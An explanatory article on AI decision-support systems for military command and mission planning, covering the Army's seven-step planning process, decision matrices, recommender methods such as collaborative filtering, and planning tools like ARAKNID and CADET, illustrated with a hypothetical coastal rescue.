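# AI decision-support recommendations for military command and mission planning

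## Military planning and the place of a recommendation

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to organise information and propose options, leaving the decision to a person. Armed forces have so far used such systems mostly to choose targets, and the best-known American one, the Maven Smart System, developed around that task. The same kind of software can help plan a supply run, a day of flying or a rescue. In all these uses, its recommendations feed into a planning process that armies designed for people, with its own vocabulary and criteria for a good plan.

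That routine divides the work between a commander and a staff. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller et al., 2024) treats command as deciding and ordering with authority, and control as monitoring and steering what follows. The commander decides and is responsible for the result. The staff supports the commander: an intelligence officer studies the enemy and the ground, an operations officer works out movements, a logistics officer counts fuel and vehicles, and a chief of staff or executive officer keeps them all on schedule. Staffs have long ended this work by recommending a plan, so software that recommends one adds to an existing practice.

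In a hypothetical case, a crew is stranded on the coast, and either a helicopter or a boat could fetch them. The helicopter would get there sooner, but a field hospital wants it to evacuate a patient, and no other helicopter is within reach.

### The seven steps

The US Army plans with a seven-step method called the military decision-making process, which Field Manual 5-0 governs. The Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) predates the current manual but describes the same steps in practical detail.

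Step 1 is receipt of mission. Word of the stranded crew arrives, and the staff collects maps, weather reports and the higher headquarters' order. Each section also updates its running estimate, a rolling record of the facts and assumptions in its field. The commander then divides the time, giving the headquarters a third to plan and leaving at least two thirds for subordinates, here the pilots and the boat's crew, to prepare. The headquarters sends a warning order before anyone has a plan, so that subordinates can start preparing.

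In step 2, mission analysis, the staff works out what the order requires. It separates the tasks the order states from those it implies, lists shortages and constraints, and drafts a mission statement covering who, what, when, where and why. The commander issues an intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, key tasks and desired end state. The Army asks for three to five sentences, clear enough for leaders two levels down to remember, because the intent is most useful when the plan has stopped working and nobody can ask for new orders. For the rescue, the intent might be to bring the crew back alive and to keep a way of moving the badly hurt throughout. A boat skipper who loses radio contact can act on that, and a planner can see from it that a fast rescue has failed if it leaves the patient to die.

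At this stage the commander also approves the criteria for comparing plans, before any plans exist. According to the U.S. Army, setting the criteria first removes one source of bias. A proper criterion has a title, a definition, a unit of measure, a benchmark and a formula showing whether higher or lower values are better. One of the Army's examples is casualties over the whole operation, with a benchmark of 136, where fewer is better.

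Step 3 is the development of courses of action. A course of action (COA) is one candidate plan for the mission, stating who does what, where, when and with which resources. "Send the helicopter" is the germ of one, and "send the boat" of another. A COA has to pass five tests, and the staff should reject it if it fails any of them:

- It is feasible if the force has, or can get, the resources it needs. A boat without fuel for the return trip fails.
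- It is acceptable if the result justifies the cost and the risk.
- It is suitable if it accomplishes the mission within the commander's intent.
- It is distinguishable if it differs in substance from the other COAs. The same helicopter on a slightly different route would hardly count.
- It is complete if it covers the whole job, from departure to the crew's safe return, with a task for everyone involved.

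Planners often evade the requirement that their options be distinguishable. Brender (2025), drawing on his experience teaching the process, describes in *Risk-Decision Methodology* staffs that habitually produce the plan they already intended "with two throwaways". He recommends listing the main risks to the mission and finding more than one way to counter each. For instance, air defences might be countered with artillery or deception, and each would give a different plan.

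In step 4, COA analysis, the staff war-games each plan. One side briefs an action, the other briefs a reaction, and the first adjusts with a counteraction. The leader then judges what happened, and the next turn begins. The intelligence officer plays the enemy and tries to win. Staffs often estimate casualties and relative strength with a calculator that compares the two forces, but they rely on judgement for morale, terrain and the civilian population. In the rescue, the staff may only need to test the plan against fog.

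War-gaming also produces branches and sequels. A branch is a prepared change to the current plan if events diverge from it (the fog comes in, the helicopter turns back, the boat sails), and a sequel is the plan for the next phase. The U.S. Army suggests spending only a third of the available time on the base plan and the rest on branches and sequels. War-gaming also exposes shortages. If the plans together require more than the force has, as they do with the helicopter, the staff recommends priorities based on the situation, the intent and the commander's guidance.

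The staff compares the COAs in step 5 and recommends one for the commander's approval in step 6. The commander may accept the recommendation, alter it, substitute a different plan, or reject everything and have the staff start again. In step 7 the staff turns the chosen COA into an order, checks it against the orders of higher and neighbouring headquarters, and issues it once the commander has approved it. Brender would keep the rejected plans as branches, so that if the helicopter plan is chosen, the boat plan remains available in case of fog.

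Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, reports that observers at the Army's training centres consistently see better results from staffs that have rehearsed the process before they arrive. Larger headquarters go through the process repeatedly, so software that advises them would be giving advice every day. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a paper on planning in large-scale combat, matches a division's routine meetings to the steps: the daily update serves as a small mission analysis, a working group develops courses of action, and short daily orders carry the approved changes.

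### Comparing plans in a decision matrix

Most staffs compare COAs with a decision matrix, a table with a row for each criterion and a column for each COA. The U.S. Army acknowledges that there is no best way to fill it in. A staff can write short notes on advantages and drawbacks, mark pluses and minuses, score each result from 0 to 100, or give low numbers to good results and add them up, so that the lowest total wins. Adding is quick, but the Army warns that it can give a gallon of fuel the same weight as a casualty.

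Weights are meant to prevent that. The staff multiplies each rank by the importance of its criterion, which increases the penalty for doing badly on the most important criteria, according to Army Chemical Review (2016). In its example of two COAs and two criteria, COA A is better on the more important criterion and COA B is better on the less important one.

| Criterion | No weights: A / B | Double weight on the more important: A / B | Double weight on the less important: A / B |
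|---|---|---|---|
| More important | 1 / 2 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 |
| Less important | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 4 / 2 |
| Total (lowest wins) | 3 / 3 | 4 / 5 | 5 / 4 |

Plans A and B tie without weights, and misplacing the weight makes B win instead of A. Even the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) contained errors in how to weight criteria, which the Army corrected in April 2016. Weighting also has mathematical problems more serious than a misplaced multiplier. The Army treats the matrix as a starting point for discussion between commander and staff, which seems about right.

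### What the software does

The term "AI decision-support system" has no agreed definition. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes such a system by six functions. It *ingests* data such as weather, positions, fuel states, orders and chat messages into a store that it keeps up to date. It *generates* information suited to each user's job, for example by showing a logistics planner which units will run short and how to resupply them. It *enables* users to build their own displays and workflows. It *automates* some of the steps that follow a decision, such as formatting and sending messages. It *shares* the store with other authorised users, filtering by classification, and it *interfaces* with existing military systems so that users do not have to retype data.

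Recommending belongs under *generate*, but it depends on the other functions. A ranking of helicopter against boat, for example, is no more reliable than the fuel figure it uses. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined two possible uses, ammunition resupply and the planning of daily air missions, and concluded that access to data was a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Much of the data such a system would need is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

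Joint all-domain command and control (JADC2, or CJADC2 when it includes allies) is the US concept of linking sensors, commanders and forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. In the rescue, it would let a headquarters see the boat and the helicopter side by side even if they belonged to different services.

### Where a recommendation can enter

Software can propose something at nearly every step of the process. For the stranded crew, the proposals might look like this:

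| Step | What software could recommend |
|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | A planning timetable; which units to warn first |
| 2. Mission analysis | Draft tasks, assumptions and shortages; criteria for the comparison |
| 3. COA development | Candidate plans using the helicopter, the boat or both |
| 4. COA analysis | Weak points to war-game; changes and branches |
| 5. COA comparison | A ranking of the plans, with reasons |
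| 6. COA approval | Nothing new: the commander decides with the ranking in hand |
| 7. Orders | Draft wording, timings and task lists |

Soldiers have already tried several of these. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Thad Weist and Skyler Kepley, Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which two students with a set of AI agents did a mission analysis in two hours, while a staff of fourteen took about five. The agents wrote clear mission statements but could not draw maps, and they left out risk assessments because their instructions had gaps. The experiment was a single trial, scored by how closely the output matched the human staff's, so it is weak evidence of whether either analysis would have led to a good plan. An agent also proposed the criteria for judging COAs, and those criteria influence the ranking even if people later do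 the comparison by hand.

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division limited AI more strictly and did not let it develop COAs during an exercise. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, recount how their staff used AI to pull tasks out of the division's order, turn a plans officer's spoken description into a formatted draft, and think up awkward questions for the planners. They argue that a headquarters decides what is decisive and how much risk to run when it develops COAs, and that this depends on tactical imagination and the commander's own sense of acceptable risk. Their caution had some basis, since the tools invented control measures that were not in the original order and miscalculated travel times by thirty to sixty minutes, which could easily rank the boat above the helicopter.

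Army researchers are working on uses of AI that the captains put off limits. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental tool that generates options and helps planners compare them. Soldiers tried it in a large exercise in July 2026. McDowell and colleagues would go further and merge the steps, with software analysing each course of action as it creates it and people correcting the result by speech or sketch.

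The captains are right that generating options matters more than formatting them, since a commander cannot pick a plan that nobody proposed. But software can still have a role in generating them, because a tired staff that offers two throwaway options also narrows the commander's choice. A system that suggested sending the boat for the crew while the helicopter collected the patient would have been worth using.

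### Prediction, order and weapon

A recommendation usually rests on several predictions, but it also depends on a judgment about priorities. Suppose the boat is predicted to reach the crew before dark. Recommending the boat still requires someone to decide that keeping the helicopter free is worth a slower rescue. Two commanders who accept the same prediction can therefore reasonably want different recommendations.

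The predictions also vary in quality. A separate CSET report on these systems distinguishes forecasts based on physical laws from forecasts of what people will do, which lack accurate models and direct observations. A single score for the boat plan may combine a forecast of the first kind (the boat's travel time) with one of the second (whether a hostile patrol will interfere) without making this clear to the reader.

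A recommendation, unlike an order, does not bind the people who receive it, but software can leave few steps between the two. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe Maven automatically sending target information and fire orders to artillery units once a human has approved them. That approval is the only step between the recommendation and its execution, and the order's authority still comes from the person who approves it.

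A decision-support system gives its recommendation to an officer, who can refuse it. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets with no further human decision. Automatic engagement is older than the present interest in AI. Patriot and Aegis, air-defence systems that the US military deployed in the 1980s, could engage incoming missiles and aircraft by themselves when their operators switched them into that mode.

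## Adapting recommenders built for commerce, sport and games

Commercial software often gives people a ranked list of options that they are free to ignore. Online shops rank products, and LinkedIn suggests colleagues. Defence researchers have tried to adapt these methods for military use. They have also tried to adapt a model that helps football managers pick a team, and programs that beat champions at chess and Go. Each method originally relied on something a military headquarters lacks, such as millions of customers, a long record of matches or rules that never change, so adapting it largely means finding a substitute.

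### Users, objects, ratings and a model

*Recommender Systems for the Department of Defense and Intelligence Community* (Gadepally, Hancock and colleagues, 2016), a survey from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, divides a recommender into four parts. Users are the people whose behaviour the system records, or who receive its advice. Objects are the things it can recommend, such as products, documents or courses of action. A rating measures how useful an object was to a user. The user may give it directly, with stars or a thumbs-up, or the system may infer it from clicks, downloads or time spent on a page. The model estimates the missing ratings from the known ones, and the system lists the objects with the highest estimates first.

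Designers can add rules as a final step. A headquarters could favour options that support a particular objective, just as a shop may favour products with large profit margins. For the stranded crew, the users would be commanders and the objects would be plans such as sending the boat. The ratings, which are the hardest of the three to find, would be commanders' verdicts on similar plans in earlier rescues.

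### Five analysts and six documents

Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will think of an object from the opinions of people who have agreed with that person before. In Gadepally and colleagues' worked example, five analysts search online documents for news of cyber attacks and rate what they read from 1 (useless) to 5 (very useful). Analyst 1 has not read documents 5 and 6, and the system must recommend which of them she should read next.

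| Analyst | Doc 1 | Doc 2 | Doc 3 | Doc 4 | Doc 5 | Doc 6 | Similarity to analyst 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | ? | ? | – |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −0.79 |

The similarity scores come from the four documents that everyone has rated. A simple measure treats each analyst's four ratings as a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between two of them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

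sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For analysts 1 and 2, this formula gives a similarity of 0.975. But because all the ratings are positive, even analysts with opposite tastes look similar. Analyst 5 disliked what analyst 1 liked best, yet the pair scores about 0.80. Subtracting each analyst's own average first corrects this. Analyst 1 averages 4 on the shared documents, so her ratings become (1, −1, 0, 0). Analyst 2 averages 2.25, so the ratings become (0.75, −1.25, −0.25, 0.75). The dot product is now 2.0 and the lengths are 1.41 and 1.66, which gives a similarity of 0.85. The similarity between analysts 1 and 5 drops from about 0.80 to −0.79.

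The system then keeps only the analysts who score at least 0.5, here analysts 2 and 4. It starts from analyst 1's average and adjusts it by how far each neighbour rated the new document above or below that neighbour's usual level, with the more similar neighbour counting for more. The neighbours' averages now cover all six documents, and come to 2.17 and 3.33. Analyst 2 therefore put document 5 above the usual level by 0.83 and document 6 below it by 1.17. For analyst 4 the gaps are 0.67 and 1.33. The two similarity scores add up to 1.56, so the predictions are:

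Document 5: 4 + (0.85 × 0.83 + 0.71 × 0.67) / 1.56 = 4.76

Document 6: 4 − (0.85 × 1.17 + 0.71 × 1.33) / 1.56 = 2.76

Analyst 1 should read document 5. (The article prints 2.97 for document 6, an arithmetic slip that does not change the order.)

The calculation doesn't depend on what the documents contain, which is convenient because nobody has to write down why a document is useful. This would be more worrying if the rows were commanders and the columns were rescue plans. The system would then show a commander what like-minded colleagues preferred, which may differ from what would have worked, and the prediction might rest on only two colleagues.

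### Which military tools pass the strict test

Gadepally and colleagues count a system as a recommender only if it takes account of past user behaviour. They also expect a recommender to push information to people who have not asked for it, whereas a search engine responds to queries.

Several of the laboratory's own tools passed in 2016. Dynamic Customization of Content Filtering let an analyst mark social media posts as relevant or irrelevant and rebuilt its filter after each batch of feedback. Delve suggested documents based partly on the order in which people had browsed earlier ones. Two other tools failed because analysts had to look for reports themselves. Global Pattern Search at Scale put intelligence reports on a map, and Structured Knowledge Space searched them by person, place or date. The laboratory planned to have the map tool profile its users and suggest reports, and saw ways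 to extend the search tool.

The tools that passed the test recommend things to read. Software that recommends what to do tends to fail, because it usually works from stated goals rather than past choices. A decision matrix fails, as do the air-planning and rescue-planning methods described later in this section. Failing is not necessarily a flaw, since a system that learns from past choices also reproduces past habits, including a staff's habit of presenting its preferred plan alongside two alternatives it doesn't take seriously. The distinction still helps a buyer decide what to inspect: the values someone entered into an optimiser, or whose choices a true recommender learned from.

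### What breaks in the transfer

A shop can judge a recommendation by whether the customer bought the product, which it soon knows. Military recommendations are harder to judge because commanders want to know whether an action raised the chance of mission success, and they never see how the alternatives would have turned out. For example, if a boat brings a crew back, nobody learns how a helicopter would have done. Designers therefore use simulated outcomes or expert ratings instead. Simulations, like other forecasts, predict a boat's fuel use better than the behavior of a hostile patrol.

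Past cases are scarce as well. Commercial systems learn from millions or billions of users, but Gadepally and colleagues expected defence systems to have only hundreds or thousands. Some command tasks have even less data. *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021), a two-volume RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, reports that personnel recovery (finding and bringing back isolated people) has no simulator and only dozens of past cases. It also reports that Army staffs neither standardise nor routinely record the products of their planning process. Existing cases may also come from a different kind of war. Designers can ask experts for the missing numbers, or use the context of each case to select the few records that resemble the present situation.

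Park, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Recommendation Systems for Supporting Command and Control (C2) Workflow*, built a system of the second sort for South Korean command staffs. It recommends information, not plans, and it works in four steps:

1. It discards records that have little to do with the user's present situation (time, place and so on), and keeps those of people who send the user information or receive it in the command process.
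2. It reduces the number of features that describe each record. Every added detail of context makes the table emptier, so the system adds features one at a time, best first, and stops when a further one no longer improves its classification of the data.
3. It applies collaborative filtering, with a similarity score that also takes account of differences in context.
4. It applies rules that people wrote beforehand. One example ranks information from a higher headquarters above information from a subordinate unit, and another moves reports from outside the unit's area of interest down the list.

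Security rules made real military data unavailable, so the team adapted two civilian datasets. They treated records of music played in cars as messages to troops on the move, with genre standing in for message type, and restaurant visits as patrol reports. The average error on the music data was 0.83 on a five-point scale, against 0.89 for the best ordinary method. On the restaurant data, it was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 2, against 0.63. These modest gains show that context helps to predict taste in music and restaurants. It is not known whether an operations officer's need for reports follows similar patterns.

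Errors also cost more. A poor film recommendation wastes an evening. Money gives a firm an obvious measure of what it risks, but Gadepally and colleagues found no accepted equivalent for military readiness. The usual substitutes are an explanation, a confidence figure and a person who decides. Park and colleagues chose a form of collaborative filtering that calculates directly from stored records, because a user can trace a suggestion back to the people and situations behind it. (Research on medical triage tries something different, matching the system to the attributes of a particular decision-maker.)

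Customers seldom try to defeat a shop's recommender, but an enemy who learns that a military system prefers coastal routes can prepare an ambush there. Insiders can be a problem too. Gadepally and colleagues warn that someone who works out how a recommender behaves could feed it inputs that determine what another user sees. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), an essay on the American strategist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, makes the broadest objection. It argues that machine-learning predictions get worse where data is sparse, biased or deliberately corrupted, so success in business or healthcare is weak evidence that the technology will work in command. Following Clausewitz, it adds that war is directed at an opponent who reacts.

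The point about reaction is sound, and it is why designers include an opponent in the simulation or use game theory. The essay's larger conclusion, that AI cannot reliably even complement human judgement in command, is harder to accept. The essay tests no system, and it acknowledges that machine learning makes some standardised work, including logistics, faster and more precise. Logistics information, such as how far the boat can go on its fuel, improves a commander's judgement.

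In 2016 Gadepally and colleagues observed that government bodies took much longer than firms to develop and revise software, while their adversaries kept changing. That year the Air Force also cancelled an upgrade to its air operations centres that was to have included automated decision aids. One remedy for slow updates is to keep whatever changes often outside the learned model, so that a staff can rewrite a rule about its area of interest in an afternoon without retraining the model.

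The other difference is the users' expertise, which partly helps the military. Commercial designers assume that customers are untrained and paying little attention, whereas staff officers train on their systems, use them daily and can handle more controls. Officers can also supply ratings and rules that are missing from the data. However, they will want reasons before they act on a suggestion, and they often face a deadline.

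### A football line-up as a model for force design

Football managers, like military commanders, have to fit limited resources to a particular opponent, and they have far better records of past contests than any army. Bowler, Traub and Hall (2023), in *Force Design Using A.I., Digital Engineering, and Wargaming*, propose adapting a football line-up model to decide what a force should consist of and where to position it. They were not neutral, since two of them worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a defence contractor, and the third founded AlphaPlay, the company behind the football model.

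The model starts from how often home teams win, then adjusts that estimate for each match using the features of teams and players that went with winning in past matches. For a game between Manchester City and Manchester United, it used 600 features and gave City a 58.9 per cent chance of winning. A chart showed how much each leading feature raised or lowered the estimate. The paper interprets the chart as pointing to the playmaking of City midfielder İlkay Gündoğan and the assists of United's Marcus Rashford, rather than to City's goalscorer, Erling Haaland, where most people would look. It advises City to build its attacks through Gündoğan and put pressure on Rashford.

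The paper demonstrates only that sample output. It does not report how often such predictions came true, or any team that won more by following them. It also treats predictions as advice. A midfielder may create more chances in matches his side is already dominating, and routing every attack through him would then gain little.

The military half is an argument by analogy. The line-up corresponds to where forces are positioned, the squad to what the force consists of, and a player's statistics to a weapon's range, accuracy and chance of survival. The chart a commander would see is hypothetical and uses no war-game data. Bowler and colleagues acknowledge that nobody keeps records of conflicts in a standard form like a sports box score. They propose producing the data in digital war-games, possibly with AI agents replacing the human players to make this faster.

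War-games would supply plenty of data, but unlike football results, their outcomes would depend on the designers' assumptions. If the rules let a missile battery hit nine times out of ten, the model will rate missile batteries highly. The most useful feature to borrow is probably the chart showing how each factor changes the prediction. A rescue planner would learn more from seeing that fog lowers the helicopter plan's estimated chance of success by fifteen percentage points (an invented figure) than from seeing only an overall estimate of 70 per cent, and could challenge the estimated effect of fog.

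### Matching methods to command problems

Programs that beat champions at games have encouraged hopes that similar software could plan military operations. Walsh and colleagues tested the idea by rating ten command processes and ten games and test environments, from noughts and crosses to StarCraft II, on the same ten characteristics. The ratings run from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent). The rescue in the table shows what each characteristic might look like in practice.

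| Characteristic | In the rescue |
|---|---|
| Operational tempo | The crew needs help before dark |
| Rate of environment change | New patrol routes make last month's plans obsolete |
| Problem complexity | Two craft, several routes, many possible start times |
| Reducibility into simpler parts | The crew and the patient compete for one helicopter |
| Data availability | Few comparable rescues on this coast |
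| Clutter and noise | Fishing boats conceal a hostile one on radar |
| Unpredictable results of actions | The helicopter may be unable to land |
| Clarity of goals | How much delay is a free helicopter worth? |
| Incomplete information | Nobody knows where the patrol is |
| Operational risks and benefits | Lives |

The median game had 2.5 of the ten characteristics, and the median command process had nine. Chess has three: tempo, complexity and interlocking parts. Games scored higher than command processes only on tempo, because most games finish within an hour.

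The other half of the framework rates AI methods on eight capabilities. Computational efficiency is how time and memory use grow with the size of the problem, and data efficiency is how many examples the method needs. A sound method returns only valid plans, and an optimal one returns the best of them. A robust method gives tolerable results in unforeseen conditions, and a method that learns improves with experience. Explainability is whether an expert can understand the output, and assuredness is whether an expert can verify that the system works as intended.

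A panel of AI researchers then judged how much each capability matters for each characteristic, and rated 36 of the 80 pairings as extremely important. To score a method for a problem, an analyst multiplies the two ratings in each of those 36 pairings and adds the products. Robustness mattered for nine of the ten characteristics. The methods that learn scored poorly on robustness, and all of them scored zero for assuredness.

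The oddest result is in chess, where alpha-beta pruning scores 85 and AlphaZero scores 33, although AlphaZero plays stronger chess. Alpha-beta pruning is an old search method that abandons a line of play once it cannot beat one already found. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself by playing against itself. It scores low because it got zeros for data efficiency, robustness, explainability and assuredness, and the formula penalizes zeros. Walsh and colleagues reply that they designed the score for real-world uses, where those qualities matter. That is reasonable, but the chess result shows that the score does not predict how well a system performs.

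The rating also shares a weakness with the decision matrix. It adds up the products, so a method can offset a disqualifying zero with high scores elsewhere. None of the ten methods the team rated was a large language model, so anyone judging a tool like COA-GPT has to do a new rating.

### RAND's three case studies

The second volume applies the framework to three tasks. One is master air attack planning, in which staff assign aircraft to the next day's missions. This resembles scheduling delivery vans, but the aircraft must also refuel from tankers in mid-air. Walsh and colleagues used a test problem with 20 aircraft, four tankers, eight bases and 50 possible missions, each with a notional value. They compared a commercial solver, which searches for the plan with the greatest total value, with a "greedy" rule that schedules missions in order of importance until the aircraft run out.

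The greedy rule came within 17 per cent of the best possible value in two seconds. The solver needed ten minutes to overtake it and ten hours to come within 2 per cent. The solver scheduled 32 missions and the greedy rule 31, but the solver coordinated missions in the same area so that each tanker flight refuelled 7.5 of them on average, against 2.6 under the greedy rule. The greedy rule does not account for the resources a mission uses. In the rescue, it would give the helicopter to whichever task came first on the list, even if the boat could do that task and only the helicopter could carry the patient.

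The greedy rule scored 199 in the framework and the solver scored 176. A combination, in which the solver starts from the greedy plan and improves it while time allows, scored 200. The one-point lead is not meaningful, and the team did not report running the combination. The approach is still sensible because a staff would have a usable plan immediately and a better one by the time it had to issue orders.

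The sensor study used StarCraft II, the strategy game in which researchers also tested COA-GPT. A simulated aircraft had to position itself to identify two moving ground units as friend or foe. The ordinary game has little sensor noise, so the team added enough that the sensor was right only half the time beyond a certain distance. One program learned by trial and error alone. The other learned when to follow recommendations from an advisory module, which used the sensor's error rates to calculate which position would yield the most information.

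With a perfect sensor, the learner came close to the maximum score after about 50 hours of game time, with or without the adviser. With a noisy sensor, only the learner with the adviser had learned to watch both targets after 200 hours. This is the study's best evidence for combining methods because the comparison was controlled, though it involved only two targets circling on fixed paths over a map without obstacles. Engineers could also fit the system to another sensor by giving the adviser new error tables, without retraining the rest.

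The third case is close to the running example. An aircrew has gone missing over unfriendly territory, and the commander wants the crew back first and its secret equipment secured or destroyed second. An expert estimates how strongly each condition or action helps or hinders the others, on a scale from −1 to 1. Software combines the estimates into probabilities and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side could gain by departing alone. It values outcomes as follows:

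Utility = 0.8 × (crew secured) + 0.2 × (equipment secured)

Limits on resources left the rescuers 30 of 64 possible strategies. The solution was a mixture of two, with 33.2 per cent of the weight on mobilising recovery teams and then neutralising threats, and 66.8 per cent on sending drones, keeping in touch with the crew and then securing or destroying the equipment. The plan with more weight never mobilises the recovery teams, although the formula makes the crew four times as important as the equipment. A commander would want to know why, and the explanation is probably in the table of estimated strengths, which the authors call the crux of the method.

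Rating the two arrangements on the framework's scales gave a suitability score of 192 for the human with software and 138 for the human alone. No staff planned a recovery both with and without the software, and the model assumes a perfectly rational enemy. The study concludes that command problems call for hybrids of several methods, or of people and software. The sensor experiment supports this conclusion directly, while the air-planning and recovery cases make it plausible.

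### Judging whether an aid will transfer

Walsh and colleagues recommend rating the problem, rating the method, comparing the two, choosing measures, and then building and testing. With the lessons from commerce and sport added, a headquarters could proceed like this:

1. Name what the aid learns from or maximises in its home field, and what will take its place. If nobody can say what counts as a good rescue and who will judge it, there is nothing for the software to aim at.
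2. Rate the home problem and the command problem on the ten characteristics. Any that appears only in the command problem marks a condition the aid has never faced.
3. Count the comparable past cases. Thousands of ratings may support collaborative filtering. A few dozen rescues will not, and the designers should use rules, expert estimates or an optimiser.
4. Let someone who knows how the aid ranks options play the enemy. Then alter the inputs slightly: if half an hour's error in the boat's travel time reverses the ranking, users need to see that.
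5. Before building anything, choose measures of whether the aid behaves as intended, whether it improves the staff's work, and whether the headquarters can maintain it. Test it against the unaided staff and against a crude rule, which may turn out to be hard to beat.
6. Reject the aid, accept it, or accept it once a named gap is closed. If the gap affects only part of the task, use the aid for the rest. It could work out when the boat would arrive and leave the patrol to the intelligence officer.

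## How software generates courses of action

Software can generate courses of action in three main ways. It can fill in templates that people wrote beforehand, expand a rough plan while working out how the enemy might reply, or have a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) write plans from a description of the situation. For the stranded crew, the three would look something like this:

| | Templates | Adversarial planning | Language model |
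|---|---|---|---|
| Input | "Recover the crew", with a list of craft and their fuel | "Send the boat up the coast", with a guess at what the patrol will do | The order, the terrain and the position of every unit, in words |
| Procedure | Fit each craft into a stored rescue routine and check its fuel | Add the tasks the trip needs, the patrol's likely reply and an answer to that reply | Write a plan that suits the description and the doctrine in the prompt |
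| Output | Many complete plans | One detailed timetable | A few named plans with reasons |
| Typical failure | Misses any plan that nobody stored | Prepares for a reply the patrol would never make | Leaves out something important, such as the patient |

### Filling in templates

ARAKNID is a planning system that DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, funded to draw up plans across several services within seconds. Putting together a new combination of sensors and weapons normally takes days, according to *Recommender System Metaheuristic for Optimizing Decision-Making Computation* (2023), an article by engineers at Raytheon BBN and two other companies. ARAKNID works in four steps:

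1. An officer requests an effect on a target, such as identifying an unknown aircraft.
2. Software agents, each with authority over certain forces, look in their playbooks for ways to produce that effect. Each play is a hierarchical task network, which breaks a task into subtasks and records what each one depends on. To identify something, for example, an aircraft flies near it, takes a sensor reading and sends the data to a computer that can recognise the image.
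3. The agents fill the play with available forces and check its preconditions, such as whether the aircraft has enough fuel to get there and back.
4. The system scores the finished plans on measures such as risk and timeliness, and ranks them.

An officer can trace every step of such a plan to a play that somebody wrote, and the system has already checked the fuel. But the system can only recombine what the playbooks contain. If nobody wrote a play in which the boat takes the crew to a safe beach and the helicopter collects them after delivering the patient, the commander will not see that option.

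The other difficulty is the number of combinations. ARAKNID took an average of 9.8 milliseconds to build and check one plan. Fifty sensors, fifty aircraft or ships and twenty start times make 50,000 combinations, which would take about eight minutes at that rate.

The engineers used a recommender to estimate how a plan would rank before the system built it, based on known features of the combination, such as the type of craft or its distance from the target. The system then builds only the most promising combinations, and the recommender can rank the finished plans for the user. The full version also uses users' ratings of similar plans, which makes it a recommender in the strict sense, although it was trained on generated data rather than the judgments of real commanders. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best settings over many rounds, tuned the recommender in just under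 an hour.

The engineers ran two tests, each against a baseline that built every possible plan. In ARAKNID itself, they replaced the trained recommender with simple rules, such as preferring the closest craft or those with the fewest other tasks. The rules cut computing time by 87.5 per cent, and the plans scored within 9.5 per cent of the best available, except under one rule that considered only the chance of a successful engagement and fell 13.6 per cent short. The trained recommender was tested in a larger simulated system, where it cut computing time by 91.7 per cent and came within 9.1 per cent of the best score when set only to maximise the score. Scores dropped considerably when it also had to offer varied plans and match users' preferences.

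Cutting the time by 87.5 per cent would reduce the eight-minute wait to about one minute, which seems well worth a slightly worse plan. But the averages don't show which plans the pruning removed. A rule that favours the closest craft might discard the boat, and the staff would not notice until fog grounded the helicopter.

Both tests also assumed that the enemy does nothing new and that every action has exactly the result the model predicts. The article acknowledges that the real problem involves chance and an opponent, and that a recommender trained in advance may not suit fast-changing conditions. The percentages therefore measure how quickly the software solves a simplified problem.

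### Planning against an enemy who replies

An older Army tool, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), did include an opponent. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes its design, though most of the work dates from around 2000.

A commander supplies the basic plan as a sketch and a short statement containing two to twenty main activities, and the staff adds the units, the terrain and the enemy's expected moves. CADET turns this into a timetable of up to 500 actions. This took about twenty seconds on an ordinary laptop of the time, while three or four officers typically needed two to eight hours to do the same work.

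The software expands the plan ten to twenty activities at a time. After each expansion, it assigns units, sets times, finds routes, and estimates losses and supplies before adding more detail. These calculations have to alternate because each affects the others. A unit that arrives a few minutes after the enemy has a different job from one that arrives a few minutes before, and a detour to stay out of sight uses time and fuel that the next task may need.

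CADET accounts for the enemy by using the action, reaction, counteraction routine that Army staffs already used in their war-games. Kott and colleagues give the example of one unit passing through the lines of another before attacking. Both units are vulnerable to artillery during the passage, so a rule in CADET's knowledge base checks whether the enemy has guns within range and, if so, adds an enemy bombardment to the plan. The bombardment triggers further rules that assign one friendly unit to locate the guns and another to fire back, so the counter-fire is planned before the attack begins.

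CADET stops after the third move because its designers found that a fourth added detail that wasn't useful. It was too uncertain whether the earlier moves would happen.

The routine's main weakness is that it follows a single line of play and doesn't compare alternatives. Suppose CADET assumes that the hostile patrol will chase the boat, and assigns a drone to track it. If the drone makes the chase hopeless, a sensible patrol would stay hidden and wait for the return trip, and CADET would have planned for the wrong response. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that such an error can invalidate a large part of a plan. They accepted the risk in exchange for speed and reasoning that officers could follow.

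CADET also rarely backtracks when it finds a conflict, such as a unit that cannot arrive on time. It finishes the plan, highlights the conflict and lets the user decide what to do about it. This was sensible because officers often had a remedy that was not in the knowledge base, or were willing to take the risk.

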